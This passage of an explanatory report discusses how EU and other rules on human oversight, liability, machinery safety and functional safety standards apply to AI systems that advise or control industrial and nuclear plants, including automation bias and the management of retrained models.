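| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A list of the conditions the supplier tested, and a display of failed sensors |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Practice on cases in which the AI missed a pressure rise |
| Interpret its output correctly | The predicted pressure next to the measured one |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | A way to shut the reactor down when the AI sees no danger |
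| Stop it in a safe state | A switch that leaves a conventional pressure trip in charge |

An operator who can cancel a shutdown can also defeat the protection it provides, so the fourth ability needs care. Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier could reasonably let the operator start a shutdown but not cancel one.

Asking people to be aware of automation bias is an odd way to regulate it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The oversight experiments support their argument, because people learned more from seeing an aid miss faults than from being told that it could. A warning on the login screen might satisfy the wording of Article 14, but it would probably do little to reduce the bias of an operator who has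 seen 500 good recommendations in a row.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out plant owners' own duties. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at a workplace.

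"Necessary support" could well include time, since a planner with two minutes per case has authority but little support. But Article 26 also leaves the plant owner free to organise its own resources, so a court would have to decide how much time is enough.

The plant owner must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is a short time in maintenance. If a bearing fails eight months after the first warning, the owner could lawfully have deleted that warning before anyone investigates.

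Suppliers and plant owners must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with any AI system, even the steam optimiser. The Omnibus softened this duty and clarified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A short course on the column's shared thermometer would be a sensible way to meet the duty.

### Later dates, and systems already in use

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk through product law.

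Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a gas-network safety system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

The exemption could discourage suppliers from improving old systems, because an improved system may come under the full rules while a mediocre one left unchanged stays exempt. If retraining a model counts as a significant design change, suppliers may decide not to retrain it. A plant owner that buys an exempt system can avoid this problem by writing the main requirements of Articles 14 and 26 into the contract.

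### Pumps and compressors under machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply to new machines, including pumps and compressors, from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An AI that detects dangerous vibration and shuts down a compressor could be such a component, while a model that only suggests an overhaul date is less likely to be one.

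The European Union has moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which covers products regulated mainly by sector laws. Before this change, the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to machinery directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements on AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

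After the move, the AI Act no longer applies the deployer's duties in Article 26 directly to AI in machinery. The matching requirements will cover design, human oversight, quality management, logs and incident reporting by manufacturers, but they don't have to include those duties. A plant owner with an AI-based trip on a compressor may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers, unless the system is also on the Annex III list. General workplace safety law still applies.

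### Who pays after a failure

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that a supplier runs online. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and it can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

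Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates under their control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A plant owner that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control could itself count as the manufacturer. Retraining a supplier's model on the plant's own data might be such a modification.

The directive covers little of the plant owner's own loss, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective model leaves a pump running until a seal fails and starts a fire, a burned fitter can claim against the supplier, as can a visitor whose private car burns. The plant owner can't use the directive to claim for the pump, the building or the lost production.

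The plant owner has to rely mainly on its contracts. If a pump failure costs 80,000 euros, of which 70,000 is lost production, and the contract excludes lost production, the owner recovers at most 10,000 euros, even from a supplier that admits its mistake. The owner may do better to negotiate for terms that prevent the loss, such as prompt warnings when the model drifts at other customers' plants.

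Negligence law fills only part of the gap. The claimant must generally show that someone owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. National rules differ, and some restrict claims for purely financial losses. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), an English case, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a metal works. The court awarded the company £368 for the metal in the furnace and £400 for the profit on it, but refused £1,767 for four further melts that the power cut prevented. Under that approach, an AI error that leaves a column at half rate for a week without damaging anything could be expensive but give the plant owner no claim in negligence.

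An injured worker could also argue that the plant owner was negligent in allowing only two minutes per case, or in continuing to use a model after a warning about drift. Either side could use the decision records as evidence.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on national law.

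### Why protection stays separate from optimisation

IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires these systems to be independent enough from ordinary control that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Regulators often treat such standards as good practice, although they are not law.

The standard grades each safety function by how often it may fail when it is needed. At level 2, for example, the limit is between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000. Engineers can show that a simple pressure switch and valve meet this limit because they know how the parts fail and can test them at fixed intervals. They have no comparable method for a neural network that reads two hundred measurements.

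Unless engineers build a control system to the safety standard, they can't claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, or that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). These limits still apply to an optimiser that has run for two years without causing a problem.

Separating the optimiser from the safety system has limits too, because the optimiser can raise the risk without changing that system. Suppose a safety function fails once in 200 demands and the column needs it once in ten years. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If the optimiser runs the column so close to its limits that it needs the safety function once a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years. The plant owner should therefore count how often the safety system acts before and after installing the AI.

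ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that engineers use only to develop one. Two further categories cover AI outside the safety function. In the first, the AI can still affect that function indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs it. In the second, sufficient separation and limits on the AI's behaviour rule out such effects. The steam optimiser belongs in the category for indirect effects unless engineers can show that it doesn't push the column towards its trips.

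The report also sorts AI technologies into three groups: those whose safety can be assured with existing standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a supplier could certify against. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone who writes it into a contract should check its current status.

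### Retraining a model is a change to the plant

Plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must manage changes formally. In the United States, the process safety management rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a written procedure for changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the company must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, update the operating procedures, set a time period for the change and get it authorised. It must also train the affected workers before they start up the changed process. The EU's Seveso III Directive also requires procedures for planning modifications at sites with major hazards.

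OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's specification. A retrained model can look like one because it has the same name, inputs and screen as the old model. But if the specification covers only those features, a model that behaves quite differently would still meet it. It seems safer to treat retraining as a change whenever the model can affect how the plant runs, even though neither rule was written with AI models in mind.

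A full review after every retraining may be impractical. A site with 30 models that retrain every month would need 360 reviews a year, or 1,080 hours at three hours each. Engineers could instead approve in advance any retrained model that keeps the same inputs and operating envelope and passes a fixed set of tests, including tests with sensor faults. If nine in ten models qualify, the remaining 36 full reviews take 108 hours. Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that keeps learning changes in ways the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment.

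A plant owner that turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if a power station used a maintenance model to trigger shutdowns. Under the European Union's amendments, the original supplier must then share documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A plant owner should check the manual for this restriction before using the AI for a new purpose.

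Changes can also come without notice. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so even a routine control-system update may warrant closer testing than before.

### What nuclear and cyber regulators advise

Nuclear regulators have published a lot about AI, but little of it is binding. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a project in which ONR examined two proposed uses of AI with companies and other regulators. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules, but it says the report "does not represent a formal regulatory position". Both uses analysed images, so the finding is weak evidence that an AI that controls a process would also be compatible with those rules.

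UK nuclear law sets goals instead of prescribing technology. The company that runs a site must show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and it may consider all the relevant risks over the plant's whole life. That could help justify using an AI system that adds a small risk now but speeds up the clean-up of an old, hazardous building. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, and suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation.

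The Adelard report on AI monitors and human supervision is research for ONR, so it isn't formal policy either. In September 2024, ONR and the US and Canadian nuclear regulators also published a paper on developing AI for nuclear applications. They advise companies to start from established safety engineering and to consider both the AI's autonomy and the consequences if it fails. By that measure, an AI that writes setpoints to a cooling system needs much stronger evidence than one that sorts old work orders.

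In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and cyber-security agencies from several allied countries published guidance for other industries, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise companies to understand the AI's risks, decide whether they need AI for the task at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe fallbacks. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

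They also favour designs that send data out of the control network without opening a way back in. This is straightforward in advisory mode, where the AI only needs to read measurements. Closed-loop mode needs a path back to the controllers, so an attacker who takes over the AI could change setpoints. An operating envelope in the control system would limit the damage, provided the attacker can't also change the envelope.

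### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they fail to spot the algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. The policies also legitimise the algorithms, since an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it. That person may then take the blame for the system's mistakes.

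Green's argument applies fairly well to plants, although he was writing about decisions such as those in courts and welfare offices, where the harm often falls on people with little power to object. A plant owner usually bears much of the loss from a bad setpoint, which gives it a reason to want oversight that works. But it is still easy to write "the operator can always intervene" in a safety report, and that would be true even of the day operator who caught 4 of 20 wrong recommendations.

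The best reply to Green's objection is that the law can require a sound system as well as a supervisor. In the European Commission's text of Article 14, human oversight deals in particular with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. If advisory mode doesn't change a system's classification, a supplier also can't avoid those requirements by adding an approval button. This answers much of the objection for high-risk systems, at least on paper, but neither the design duties nor the oversight duties apply to the steam optimiser.

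Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Functional safety practice already includes a modest version of the second requirement. Engineers may count an operator's response to an alarm as protection only if the alarm is independent and the operator has enough time, a clear procedure and regular training. Even then, they rarely assume that the operator will fail less than one time in ten.
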